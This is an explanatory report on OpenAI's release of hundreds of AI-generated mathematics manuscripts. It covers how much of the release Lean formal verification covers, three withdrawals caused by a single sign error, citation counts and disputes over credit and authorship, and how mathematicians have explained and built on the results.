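The Lean and Mathlib communities tested the same proof against Buzzard's four criteria. They wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then, and all of this took about a day.

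OpenAI's repository contains statement files for the same kind of comparison, in a folder named ComparatorChallenges, so outsiders can run these tests on the October results too. On 12 November, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet run them. He had no reason to think any of the tests would fail. The size of AI-generated code is one practical obstacle. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

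### How many results have certificates

The most common figure for the formalized share is 42%. It comes from OpenAI's count of 300 top-line results among the 719 remaining manuscripts, which The Verge reported on 9 October and Signal Desk summarised. Leech and colleagues apply the same percentage to the 372 families. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French article, gives 22% because it divides 162 verified main results by all 722 manuscripts.

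The number 162 probably refers to families, since OpenAI's Lean folder has one page per family. In that case the French article's figure of 22% is wrong, because it divides a number of families by a number of manuscripts. The correct share would be 162 of 372 families, or 44%, which is similar to the share of manuscripts.

| Count | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 719 | 42% | manuscripts whose top-line result OpenAI says it formalized |
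| 162 of 372 | 44% | families, on the likely reading of Actu Alt Plus |
| about 325 of 722 | 45% | papers with some Lean code, according to Xena |
| about 252 of 719 | 35% | main theorems that the Lean code states, calculated from Xena |

The last row matters most for correctness. Buzzard found that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Subtracting them leaves about 252, which fits the "about a third" that Quanta Magazine gave in November. His 290 theorems and OpenAI's 300 top-line results were clearly counted differently, so the safest estimate is that between 35% and 42% of the manuscripts have a formal proof of their main result. These figures date from October and November, and the share may have risen since.

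Paper 194, one of the 38, concerns Christer Lech's 1960 conjecture about multiplicity, a number that measures how singular a geometric object is at a point. The paper reports a proof with no restrictions, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers even the corollary impressive. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer believes the same gap exists in the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates the shapes of spaces to algebraic structures built from paths.

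According to Buzzard, OpenAI did not mislead anyone about these papers, because it never claimed that the code proved their main theorems. He suspects that some formalizations were incomplete on the day of the release and that the company published what it had. A reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could still wrongly assume that the code proves the main theorem. Each "Lean" label in the *OpenAI Math Collection* marks a whole family, which can contain several papers, so readers can't tell from the label alone which of them the code covers.

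### Three withdrawals and fourteen repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after they became public. According to Retraction Watch, the company wrote in its revision log that all three withdrawals were due to the same sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and therefore a construction that the other two used.

A sign error can be harmless, or it can invalidate a proof. If an argument relies on x − x = 0 but the correct expression is x + x, the terms add up to 2x instead of cancelling, and everything that depended on the zero fails. Authors can often repair such a mistake, but OpenAI withdrew the papers instead of correcting them.

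One of the three is *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, dated 18 September. Weil classes are topological features of certain abelian varieties, which in this paper are eight-dimensional. Mathematicians have long regarded these classes as a difficult test of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI had this paper for 18 days before the release, so it had time to look for mistakes.

None of the withdrawn papers had any Lean code. A complete formalization would have exposed the error before publication, because Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

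The company also repaired 14 other manuscripts in the first days. Leech and colleagues call this normal for research at the frontier of mathematics, and there is good evidence for that. Quanta Magazine reports that when Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but referees had missed them, and many had gone unnoticed through decades of use.

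The withdrawals and repairs affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The true share with errors could be much higher among unformalized manuscripts, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers in two days. However, Buzzard still mentioned only three retractions on 12 November, after specialists had had five weeks to look for mistakes in the most famous results.

### How one error can affect several papers

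When a manuscript uses a theorem from another one, it inherits any serious error in that theorem. Suppose that each of three unformalized manuscripts has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. If the third needs the other two, the chance that its main result has a complete and correct proof is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%.

The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two other manuscripts from the release. If each of the three independently had a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct would be about 97%. These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often OpenAI's unformalized proofs are wrong.

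A later paper that depends on a faulty theorem may still be correct, at least in part. Its proof may need only a special case that the error doesn't affect, or an older, weaker theorem may be enough. It also matters whether the paper uses the result or only cites it as background.

A complete Lean certificate protects a proof from errors in other manuscripts. If the proof uses a theorem from another manuscript, the code must include a formal proof of that theorem. Otherwise, readers can find the theorem in the list of axioms or as an explicit condition in the statement. An error elsewhere in the release therefore can't affect the Unique Games theorem.

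Errors can also spread to other people's papers. An author can label a result as conditional, as with the answer to Wall's question about two-dimensional spaces, but this only works if later authors repeat the warning. OpenAI's revision log also helps if people who use an unformalized result check the log again before they publish.

### Expert readers and OpenAI's own checks

For results without a certificate, the best evidence is that a specialist has gone through the whole argument, which takes time. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, such as 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. The first version had problems, and the eventual argument was more than 500 pages long. Quanta Magazine reports that a complete computer check came only in November 2026.

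Many early opinions on the October manuscripts were much less thorough, such as David Harvey's view that the new multiplication algorithm is plausible. His opinion carries some weight because he knows the methods and would probably have noticed if the strategy could not work. But it doesn't rule out a mistake in a long calculation, and a single wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts.

The evidence is stronger when mathematicians prove a result again in their own way, as Sandhu and Thom did for the result that not all hyperbolic groups are residually finite. Kim and Lodha also gave a short proof of a result about Thompson's group, but that result already had a certificate, so their proof mainly helps people understand it and adds little certainty.

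Computer verification doesn't establish whether a formal statement matches the question people cared about, or whether the Lean code covers the main theorem or only a corollary. Specialists have to check both. Some researchers told The Verge that the match between code and papers was inconsistent. For the quasi-Riemann theorem, specialists have checked the formal statement and worked through the ideas of the proof, so it is as certain to be correct as almost any recent result in number theory.

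OpenAI's own checks are harder to assess. Most of the attempts led to no published result, so the company must have had some way to tell successes from failures. If the model often produced convincing but wrong proofs, a process that let through only a few obvious errors would be quite good. But outsiders would need the rejected proofs to measure how well the checks worked, and the Weil paper shows that a serious error could go unnoticed for more than two weeks.

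OpenAI warned readers about the unformalized results, so a manuscript's presence in the repository is not enough reason to build on it, though it is a reason to take it seriously and, if the problem is famous, to start reading at once. If Lean has checked the main theorem, readers don't have to trust OpenAI, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

In The Verge's report, Buzzard said other mathematicians can read work that may be wrong, wait for other people to read it, or wait for a formalization. Formalization is getting faster as AI improves at it. It is likely to take longest in subjects such as algebraic geometry and four-dimensional topology, where someone must first define the basic objects in Lean and other people must check that the definitions are right.

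## Whose work the proofs rest on: the citation analysis and the dispute over credit

Lean doesn't check bibliographies, so a proof with a complete certificate can still fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses. Mathematicians had accused OpenAI of this in August. The October manuscripts cite a good deal of earlier work, and Will DePue's website *Cited by AGI* (artificial general intelligence) counts that work by author. *Több mint 20 magyar matematikus munkáját idézi az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája* (Ancsy, 2026), a Hungarian news report, describes DePue as a developer who used to work at OpenAI. The website is independent of the company.

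### How the count works

DePue took the bibliographies of all 722 manuscripts from the repository on 6 October and listed every human author named in them. Each entry that names an author adds one to that author's reference count, so an author gets five references if five manuscripts cite the same paper of theirs or if one manuscript cites five different ones. Readers can trace each count back to the manuscripts and entries it includes.

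The 722 manuscripts contain 16,576 references to work by 9,399 authors, or about 23 references per manuscript. The counts for the fifty most-cited authors add up to 2,888, which is at most about 17% of the references, because a reference to a paper that two of them wrote together is counted twice. The manuscripts therefore draw on a very broad literature.

The snapshot dates from the day of the release, so it includes the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew a day later. It doesn't include any papers or corrected bibliographies the company has added since.

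### Osamu Fujino and the minimal model program

The Japanese mathematician Osamu Fujino comes first, with 120 references in 37 manuscripts and 12 families. Fujino works on the minimal model program, which simplifies an algebraic variety in steps by contracting unnecessary parts.

To find those parts, mathematicians calculate the intersection number of each curve on the variety with the canonical class K, which comes from the formulas for measuring volume on the variety. Curves with a negative number are candidates for contraction. For example, suppose we replace a point of the plane with a curve that has one point for each direction through the original point. The new curve has intersection number −1, and contracting it gives back the plane. Lines in the plane have intersection number −3, but contracting them would shrink the entire plane to a point, so the process stops there.

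In three or more dimensions, a contraction can create a point so singular that intersection numbers with K are no longer defined. Mathematicians then replace the contracted curve with one whose intersection number with K is positive, an operation called a flip. Shigefumi Mori proved in the 1980s that the necessary flips exist in dimension three. In 2010 Caucher Birkar, Paolo Cascini, Christopher Hacon and James McKernan proved it in every dimension for varieties with fairly mild singularities.

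Fujino did much of the work of extending the program's basic theorems to log canonical singularities, the broadest class for which mathematicians expect the program to work. He later extended much of the program to complex analytic spaces, whose equations can involve infinite power series as well as polynomials.

This probably explains the high count. Anyone who runs the program on a singular variety has to justify each kind of step, and Fujino wrote many of the standard references for those steps. The manuscripts that cite him average more than three citations each to his work. Several other authors near the top of the ranking, including Jean-Pierre Demailly, Thomas Peternell and Frédéric Campana, work on the geometry of complex manifolds, where the analytic version is useful. By early December Fujino had made no widely reported comment on the ranking.

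### Three ways to rank the same authors

Counting manuscripts or families instead of references changes the order considerably. The mathematical physicist Elliott Lieb leads by manuscripts with 57, followed by James Milne with 53 and Paul Erdős with 52. Fujino is tied for tenth with Michael Aizenman and Shing-Tung Yau. Erdős leads by families with 40, followed by Terence Tao with 36 and Milne with 35, and at least 19 people are ahead of Fujino.

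The website initially shows only the fifty authors with the most references. Authors further down have at most 31 references each, so they can't appear in more than 31 manuscripts or families, which is too few to overtake these leaders.

| Author | References | Manuscripts | Families | References per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osamu Fujino | 120 | 37 | 12 | 10.0 |
| Elliott Lieb | 111 | 57 | 29 | 3.8 |
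| Terence Tao | 103 | 46 | 36 | 2.9 |
| James Milne | 92 | 53 | 35 | 2.6 |
| Paul Erdős | 78 | 52 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Shing-Tung Yau | 58 | 37 | 22 | 2.6 |
| Ewain Gwynne | 58 | 9 | 2 | 29.0 |
| Dennis Gaitsgory | 57 | 8 | 2 | 28.5 |
| Allen Hatcher | 38 | 35 | 31 | 1.2 |

Yau and Ewain Gwynne, who studies random surfaces, share twentieth place with 58 references each. Yau's come from 22 families, so removing any one would probably make little difference. Gwynne's come from only nine manuscripts, which cite him more than six times each on average. He would not be on the list if OpenAI had not tried the problems behind two families.

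The model sometimes wrote up related results as separate manuscripts, each with its own bibliography, so the same few papers can be counted many times. This also raises Fujino's citation count, because the families of related manuscripts that cite him have at least three members on average, compared with just under two across the whole release.

Counting families removes this effect, but it gives more weight to authors whose work is useful in many areas. Allen Hatcher appears in 31 families, more than Lieb, with barely one reference per manuscript. He wrote a standard algebraic topology textbook that people often cite for a definition or a well-known fact. Erdős posed a great many problems, and a paper that settles one normally cites the place where he posed it. His 40 families may therefore reflect his influence on the choice of problems as much as the use of his theorems in the proofs.

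### What a reference count leaves out

Some of the most important contributors are missing from the top fifty. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann theorem uses tools by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, but neither is on the list. Nor are Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld, whose 1983 theorem about infinite-dimensional balls is essential to the proof about Thompson's group F. Each reference counts as one, though a single reference can matter more to a proof than all the others in its bibliography.

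Readers also can't tell from the totals whether a citation is apt. A manuscript might cite a paper for a theorem that isn't in it, or credit a later survey instead of the person who had the idea. Someone has to compare the manuscript with the cited paper to find out.

Balázs Szegedy, who heads the artificial intelligence department at the Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest, gave similar warnings in a statement by HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that includes the institute. Ancsy reports that he stressed that the database is no evidence that OpenAI's results are correct and doesn't show who the best mathematicians are. He had never heard of Fujino before.

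Szegedy nevertheless considers it a serious distinction to be in the first hundred, or even the first few thousand, because the list includes every winner of the Fields Medal and the Abel and Wolf prizes. This argument is weak for the lower ranks. If all the prizewinners are among the 9,399 people listed, few famous mathematicians are missing, but someone in 3,000th place may have only a handful of references from one family.

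He also expects citations in AI-generated papers to count in researchers' careers. They don't yet have the standing of journal citations, but he thinks they could be very valuable within six months, and that provable use of someone's work should count as much as a citation in the best mathematical journal. HUN-REN had an interest in the subject, since it used its statement to publicise more than twenty Hungarians on the list, including János Kollár in eighth place and at least 16 other researchers from the Rényi Institute.

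Hiring committees would have good reason to be careful with such a measure. OpenAI chose the problems, so it influenced which fields received the most references. A company that tried a hundred more problems about random surfaces could move Gwynne far up the ranking without any change in his work. Counting families would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Szegedy's more modest point is easier to accept. He calls it progress that people can now measure some of a machine's use of mathematicians' work, and says that OpenAI's manuscripts show an attempt to cite their sources properly, whereas earlier models often invented references. But DePue could count only the references in the manuscripts, so a person whose idea is used without citation gets no credit.

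### The charge of research misconduct

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the ten results OpenAI published in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University in New York, said OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research on sphere packing.

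Mathematicians usually prove that equal spheres can't fill more than a certain share of space by finding a suitable function. In a method by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, the function must be zero or negative beyond a certain distance from the origin, and its Fourier transform must never be negative. Any function that meets these and a few technical conditions gives an upper limit on the density, but finding one that gives a low limit is difficult. OpenAI's proof used the Mellin transform to study these functions, which analyses how a function behaves under rescaling, much as the Fourier transform analyses frequencies.

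In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) objects that OpenAI presented this step as its first new idea. He and a collaborator had already used the Mellin transform prominently in a 2016 paper, which OpenAI did not cite. When he searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", their paper was the first result, though an hour later OpenAI's document ranked above it.

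Miller praised the theorem and said he was deeply impressed by the model's reasoning. He was all the more annoyed because OpenAI's paper had referred to the importance of citing sources and to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a call for action on AI in mathematical research that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed.

The other complaint concerned the proof that not every group is sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Fournier-Facio believed OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit these ideas correctly in the manuscript. He blamed the company's publicity, where it had originally said nobody had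 made progress on the problems for at least a decade.

OpenAI later corrected that wording. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results, met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. On 16 August Miller added to his statement that he had still received no reply.

The evidence for a missing citation is strong, but the evidence for misconduct is less clear because misconduct usually requires acting knowingly or recklessly. Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was deliberately and systematically ignoring other people's work, but he had read barely two pages of the document when he wrote his own statement. In that statement, he considered whether OpenAI was careless or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it couldn't find the right sources. He said he would like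 to believe the second explanation.

The people who prepared the August manuscripts with the model's help share responsibility for the omission, because they could have run the same search as Miller.

Miller was also sure that OpenAI had used his paper in training. That is likely, since the paper had been freely available online for ten years, but the model could have found the same step independently. AGMAI's recommendation to cite the papers that introduced an idea applies either way.

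Reusing known methods is normal in mathematics and needn't offend anyone. Roman Sauer admired the October solutions that use his own method. Miller and Fournier-Facio admired the August theorems but objected to how OpenAI had presented the ideas behind them.

### Papers without named authors

OpenAI lists no people as authors on the October manuscripts, a choice Henry Wilton considers an attack on mathematics as a human activity. The disagreement goes back at least to May, when OpenAI published its disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In a comment on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one reader dismissed the company's reason for not listing the people involved and suspected the company of marketing before a share sale. Another thought whoever wrote the prompt should be the author, and a third pointed out that an AI had written it.

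They were responding to *Authorship in the AI Age*, a post that points out that mathematicians cite the people whose work they rely on but don't make them co-authors. The post also describes a difficulty with merging related papers, as mathematicians sometimes do. Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved OpenAI's result in his own paper, but the only obvious author list for a merged paper would have been "Sawin and OpenAI".

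Naming an OpenAI employee as a manuscript's author would also have misled readers if nobody at the company understood the manuscript when OpenAI published it. AGMAI describes a norm under which a paper's authors should understand its argument, check that it is correct and take full responsibility for it.

The company could still have said who selected the problems, who ran the model, and who edited the manuscript on the zeta function for readability. A short list would address part of Wilton's complaint without crediting any of these people with finding the proof. It would also give readers someone to write to. In August Miller could find no contact address for the authors and had to try other ways of reaching them.

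One of the nine principles in *AI and Mathematical Research*, a September position paper by Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), is that mathematicians must rethink authorship and recognition. OpenAI's model used earlier work by Andreas Thom, the paper's third author. Participants in the Harvard summit reached a similar conclusion in October. Harvard CMSA recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts, and that mathematicians credit people for taking part in large collaborations.

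### Freely shared papers

Wilton objects to how the models learned mathematics, and better citations would not satisfy that objection. In Proofs and Prompts, he calls it a "basic financial injustice" that hugely valuable models learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made available through the open access movement, which campaigned for anyone to be able to read research for free.

OpenAI published its manuscripts freely but kept the model that wrote them, so the mathematicians who supplied the training material can't use the most valuable thing that came out of it. One can reply that people also learn from free papers, sometimes become rich with what they learn, and owe nothing in return except a citation. But a student who learns from the free literature usually contributes to it later, and can teach others.

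DePue's list would be of little use for compensating authors, because it covers only those the manuscripts cite. The model may also have learned arguments from papers that no manuscript mentions. Nobody has published a way to divide the credit for the model's general ability among the authors it learned from. Funding the mathematical community as a whole, for example through the workshops OpenAI has promised, is more practical than paying individuals, but it may not reach the people whose work the model used most.

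### Repairing the citations

In its October announcement, OpenAI mentioned a protocol for citations in the repository and promised to improve the citations in future releases, but the promise doesn't cover the papers already public. Each manuscript has a ready-made citation, which helps other people credit OpenAI but not the earlier authors whom the manuscript has overlooked.

On 24 October, four mathematicians asked students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve OpenAI's manuscripts, warning that the texts "can have incomplete citations" (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026). In their guest post on Tao's blog, *oai-math-revised*, they also asked for volunteers to review the changes in each field.

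AGMAI had said that the companies should do this work before publication rather than leave it to mathematicians afterwards. Where the models fall short, it wanted the companies to support the people who complete the work. Most missing references are probably harder to find than Miller's, which was the first result in an ordinary web search, so the volunteers will need specialists who know the older papers in each field.

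## Can mathematicians understand and use the results?

Missing and misplaced citations also make the manuscripts harder to read. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, read OpenAI's proof of it on the evening of the release. She found its citations "often irrelevant and confusing" and the rest of the paper no easier to read.

### A first reading of the Unique Games proof

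The next day, Aaronson published messages from his wife, Moshkovitz. She wrote that the paper felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". The paper named many earlier results without explaining why they applied, even though researchers had shown that some approaches of this kind cannot work.

She also had trouble finding the statements of completeness (correct encodings nearly always pass the test) and soundness (other strings usually fail it), which a specialist looks for first. She asked GPT-6 Astra for both, and it assembled them from claims scattered throughout the paper. She concluded that nobody could read the paper without help from AI.

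Few people were better prepared than she was to read the manuscript. A Lean certificate had already established that the conjecture is true, but she couldn't tell from it which idea made the proof work.

Other manuscripts may be easier. In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton wrote after a quick look that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". The matrix multiplication paper is only 13 pages, and mathematicians were extending it within weeks. *What the Machine Invented* mentions manuscripts of 170 to 200 pages, and arguments with so many parameters and nested limits that a reader has to search many sections for the central idea. Nicholas Williams's standard is that the end goal must always be human understanding, and such a paper is unfinished by that standard even if every line is correct.

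### From private reading to public lecture

Moshkovitz spent almost all her time on the proof while on sabbatical at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she studied it with Subhash Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, again with help from GPT-6 Astra.

In the last week of October she gave two whiteboard talks at the institute. On 4 November she lectured at the University of Texas at Austin to nearly 200 people, some of them online. The lecture took three hours instead of the planned two, and she still didn't reach the soundness analysis.

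She described the main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code represents a string of bits by recording whether the sum of each possible selection of those bits is even or odd. The string 101 has eight selections and becomes 01011010. Noise easily changes such sums when they include many bits. If each of 100 bits has a 1% chance of flipping, their sum keeps its parity only about 57% of the time, little better than chance. OpenAI's code keeps much of the Hadamard code's structure, but its special noise rarely changes the value of a correct encoding.

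Moshkovitz also picked out two ingredients that people could use elsewhere: a simple quadratic formula that behaves like a linear one, and a way to bound a probability using harmonic numbers (the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on). In October she still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural code.

A group of leading experts was therefore able to explain the construction to other specialists within a month. On 10 November, Aaronson wrote that experts were still working on formal write-ups, which he hoped would be easier to follow than OpenAI's.

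### Thompson's group: a shorter proof and a more general theorem

The proof that Thompson's group F is not amenable took much less time to understand. Kim and Lodha finished their simplified version, written without AI, within eight days of the release and claimed no novelty for it.

By working through the argument, Kim and Lodha saw that it depends little on F and does not need the slopes and powers of 2 in F's definition. Their general version applies to a set X that contains two separate copies of itself. Each copy contains two smaller copies, making four in all. The result concerns seven permutations of X. There is one for each of the six ways to choose two of the four smaller copies, and it carries the chosen pair, in order, onto the two larger copies. The seventh enlarges the first small copy to the first large one and leaves every point of the second large copy where it is. Kim and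 Lodha state that seven such permutations always generate a group that is not amenable.

Other authors soon used Kim and Lodha's paper alongside OpenAI's. *Thompson's group F is not weakly amenable* starts from a statement, explicit in Kim and Lodha's proof, about random finite sets of the fractions on which F acts. Bruce and Geffen refer readers to both papers. They also mention that Arimoto used the theorem to prove that T, a larger relative of F, has a property called C\*-selflessness. Arimoto had left the case of F open, and Bruce and Geffen settled it.

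### An application to division with remainder

Some mathematicians have used OpenAI's theorems without waiting for confirmation. For example, Grobner (2026), in *All totally real abelian number fields of class number one are Euclidean*, applied results about zeros of L-functions to an old question about division.

Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3 with remainder 2, and the remainder is smaller than the divisor. The same is possible for numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers, if their size is |a² − 2b²|. For example,

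5 + √2 = 2 × 2 + (1 + √2).

The divisor 2 has size 4 and the remainder 1 + √2 has size 1. Mathematicians call a number system Euclidean if, under some measure of size, division can always leave a remainder smaller than the divisor. Every Euclidean system has unique factorization into primes, but some systems with unique factorization, such as one based on √−19, are not Euclidean.

In 1973 Peter Weinberger showed that a generalized Riemann hypothesis would rule out such failures in many systems, including those based on the square root of a positive number. Władysław Narkiewicz later proved, without the hypothesis, that there were at most two exceptions among the square-root systems and at most one in a related class of cubic systems. Grobner rules out these three possible exceptions, which nobody had been able to do, as part of a theorem about all systems that consist only of real numbers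 and have commuting symmetries.

The proof depends on units, which are numbers whose reciprocals also belong to the number system. It needs enough primes p for which the units leave every nonzero remainder when divided by p. With ordinary numbers and p = 7, the powers of 3 leave all six nonzero remainders (3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1), but the powers of 2 leave only 2, 4 and 1. The powers of a number miss some nonzero remainders exactly when the number is an ℓ-th power modulo p for some prime ℓ that divides p − 1. Here 2 is the square of 3 modulo 7, and ℓ = 2 divides 6.

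OpenAI's manuscript supplies many primes p for which p − 1 has one very large prime factor and no small ones except 2. A region without zeros then limits how often the remaining factors cause a failure. Grobner needs only an extremely thin region, with no zero whose real part is above 0.999999, provided the same boundary holds for a large family of number systems at once. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not replace this result, because Grobner's argument also uses number systems whose symmetries don't commute.

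Grobner treats OpenAI's two main results as a "blackbox", to be used "once verified", so the new theorem depends on them. But OpenAI's proof of one supporting lemma seemed "very sketchy", and it was unclear whether a constant in it stayed the same for every number system, as the application requires. Grobner therefore proved a more general version in full. People find mistakes or omissions like this when they need a result for their own work.

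### New bounds and an easier argument

Liu wrote one of the first follow-up papers, dated 10 October. It summarizes the quasi-Riemann proof in about 30 pages instead of 199, although readers still need the original for many details. Liu also lowers the boundary slightly, which reduces the bound on the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10^80 by less than 1%. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the boundary to 0.8748867, which reduces the same error bound by about 2%.

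The full Riemann hypothesis made these improvements obsolete for the zeta function within six weeks. It did the same to the bound in *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), because the constant is zero if the hypothesis is true and positive if it is false. The paper's calculation assumes the 7/8 boundary and includes no examination of OpenAI's proof or Lean files.

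Results for other number systems have lasted longer. A number field is a system formed by adding the roots of a polynomial to the fractions. Cureton and Thorner proved that the zeta function of every number field has no zeros with real part above 31/32, according to *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Their theorem already has a use in computer science. A polynomial such as x^1000000 + 7x³ + 2 is short to write down, although a full list of its coefficients would have more than a million entries. *Irreducibility Testing of Sparse Polynomials over Integers is NP-hard* (2026) is about how hard it is to decide whether such a polynomial factors into smaller ones. Its argument relies on the 31/32 boundary for reliable counts of primes in number fields.

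Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, aimed for a shorter and more readable proof and accepted a much weaker boundary, 599/600. OpenAI's proof uses cubes and numbers of the form a + b√−3. Ji uses fourth powers and numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The zeta function of this system is

ζ(s) × (1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …).

The second factor is never infinite, so a zero of ζ would also be a zero of the product. Ji therefore only has to exclude zeros of this one function, whereas OpenAI's proof deals with an infinite family. Ji also takes a key estimate from earlier work by de Faveri instead of deriving it again.

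The main calculation again evaluates one average in two ways, using sums of lengths X and Y = X^(1/288). One error term is X divided by Y^(12/25), which equals X^(599/600) because 12/25 × 1/288 = 1/600. The result is very weak as a statement about primes because, ignoring constants, its error bound exceeds the number of primes up to x until x has more than 2,200 digits. It is useful because a student can see why a fixed strip without zeros exists before tackling the harder estimates for 7/8.

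### What people did and what AI did

AI had some part in most of these attempts to explain AI's proofs.

| Work | Contribution | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lodha | Short proof and generalization for Thompson's group | None in the writing |
| Moshkovitz's lectures | Explanation of the Unique Games construction | GPT-6 Astra helped her study the proof |
| Liu | Summary and small improvement of the 7/8 theorem | Codex helped with drafting, references and the search for better bounds, and Claude with auditing |
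| Ji | Shorter proof of a weaker boundary | GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof from Ji's idea |
| *What the Machine Invented* | Guide to techniques in 38 families | AI read each family and searched for earlier uses of its methods |

The guide's author, Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University, also reports a new application of one OpenAI manuscript, which gives a lower limit on the size of certain circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates. Xie used a lemma from the manuscript to obtain a limit for any fixed number of layers. The proof is to follow in a separate paper.

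A model can search for better parameters or collect scattered definitions much faster than a person. But people can read a fluent AI summary and wrongly think they understand the proof, and an error in the summary may be as hard to notice as one in the proof. Lecturing to specialists is a better test of understanding, because they can ask why a step works. Kim and Lodha's paper meets a similar test, since readers can check every step of its short argument themselves.

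### Journals, arXiv and the promised workshops

The manuscripts have remained largely outside the usual publication system. Wilton complained in October that OpenAI doesn't submit its results to journals, and *What the Machine Invented* noted that none had been through peer review. OpenAI marked their review status as "unchecked" in its own catalogue of formalizations. Journals can handle the follow-up papers normally because they have named authors who can answer a referee's questions, but a referee still has to decide what to do when a proof relies on an unrefereed OpenAI manuscript.

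Most mathematicians post preprints on arXiv, a free server that also covers physics, computer science and other fields. On 1 October, five days before OpenAI's release, arXiv introduced a limit on submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out rules for authors who use AI. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and they generated almost 9,000 support requests.

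Each person may now submit two papers a month, and rejected papers count toward the limit (Avasthi, 2026). At that rate, one person would need about 30 years to post all 722 manuscripts. Avasthi objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much research can enter the record. Even so, the server received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). OpenAI's manuscripts would have added less than 2% to that total, so their number alone would not have overwhelmed the server, though reading them is a much larger task than storing them.

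Mathematical societies have mainly issued statements about AI, while volunteers have been revising individual manuscripts. OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences and said it would soon share details. Its clearest step since then is its contribution to the Simons Foundation's October programme. Computer science staff at Moshkovitz's university organized her lecture in Austin at short notice, without relying on a special programme.

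### Whether digestion will take years

Mathematicians have worked quickly on other AI-generated proofs when they concentrated on one problem. The Komlós conjecture says that, given any number of vectors of length at most 1, you can choose a plus or minus sign for each so that no coordinate of the signed sum exceeds a fixed constant in absolute value. An AI agent called Odin found the first proof, which was very technical. According to *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026), Bandeira then wrote up a simpler version, and Karingula and Lovett found a proof that avoids most of the heavy machinery.

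The startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove a conjecture about quantum computing by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. It told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before announcing it in early November. By the time he wrote about it, experts had gone through the proof, and four computer scientists had written an exposition. OpenAI could also have shared its most important results with experts before announcing them, though hardly all 372 families at once.

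A forecast that understanding the results will take years already looks too pessimistic for individual theorems. Explaining the main idea took about a week for the Thompson's group result and about a month for the Unique Games proof. Wilton's estimate that it would take months to check and digest the dozen or so results he cared about most still seems reasonable.

Understanding the whole collection will more likely take years. Most of the early follow-up work concerns a few famous results, and even the AI-assisted guide covers only about a tenth of the families. Specialists in different fields can work at the same time, but they also have new results to read. In late October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time any program needs for the hardest 3SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 8 November Aaronson wondered "when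 if ever we'll have time to digest it all". Two weeks later he was writing about two new proofs that VP ≠ VNP, released on the same day. The less famous families from October may take longest to be understood, because few specialists will spend a month on one of them while solutions to better-known problems keep appearing.
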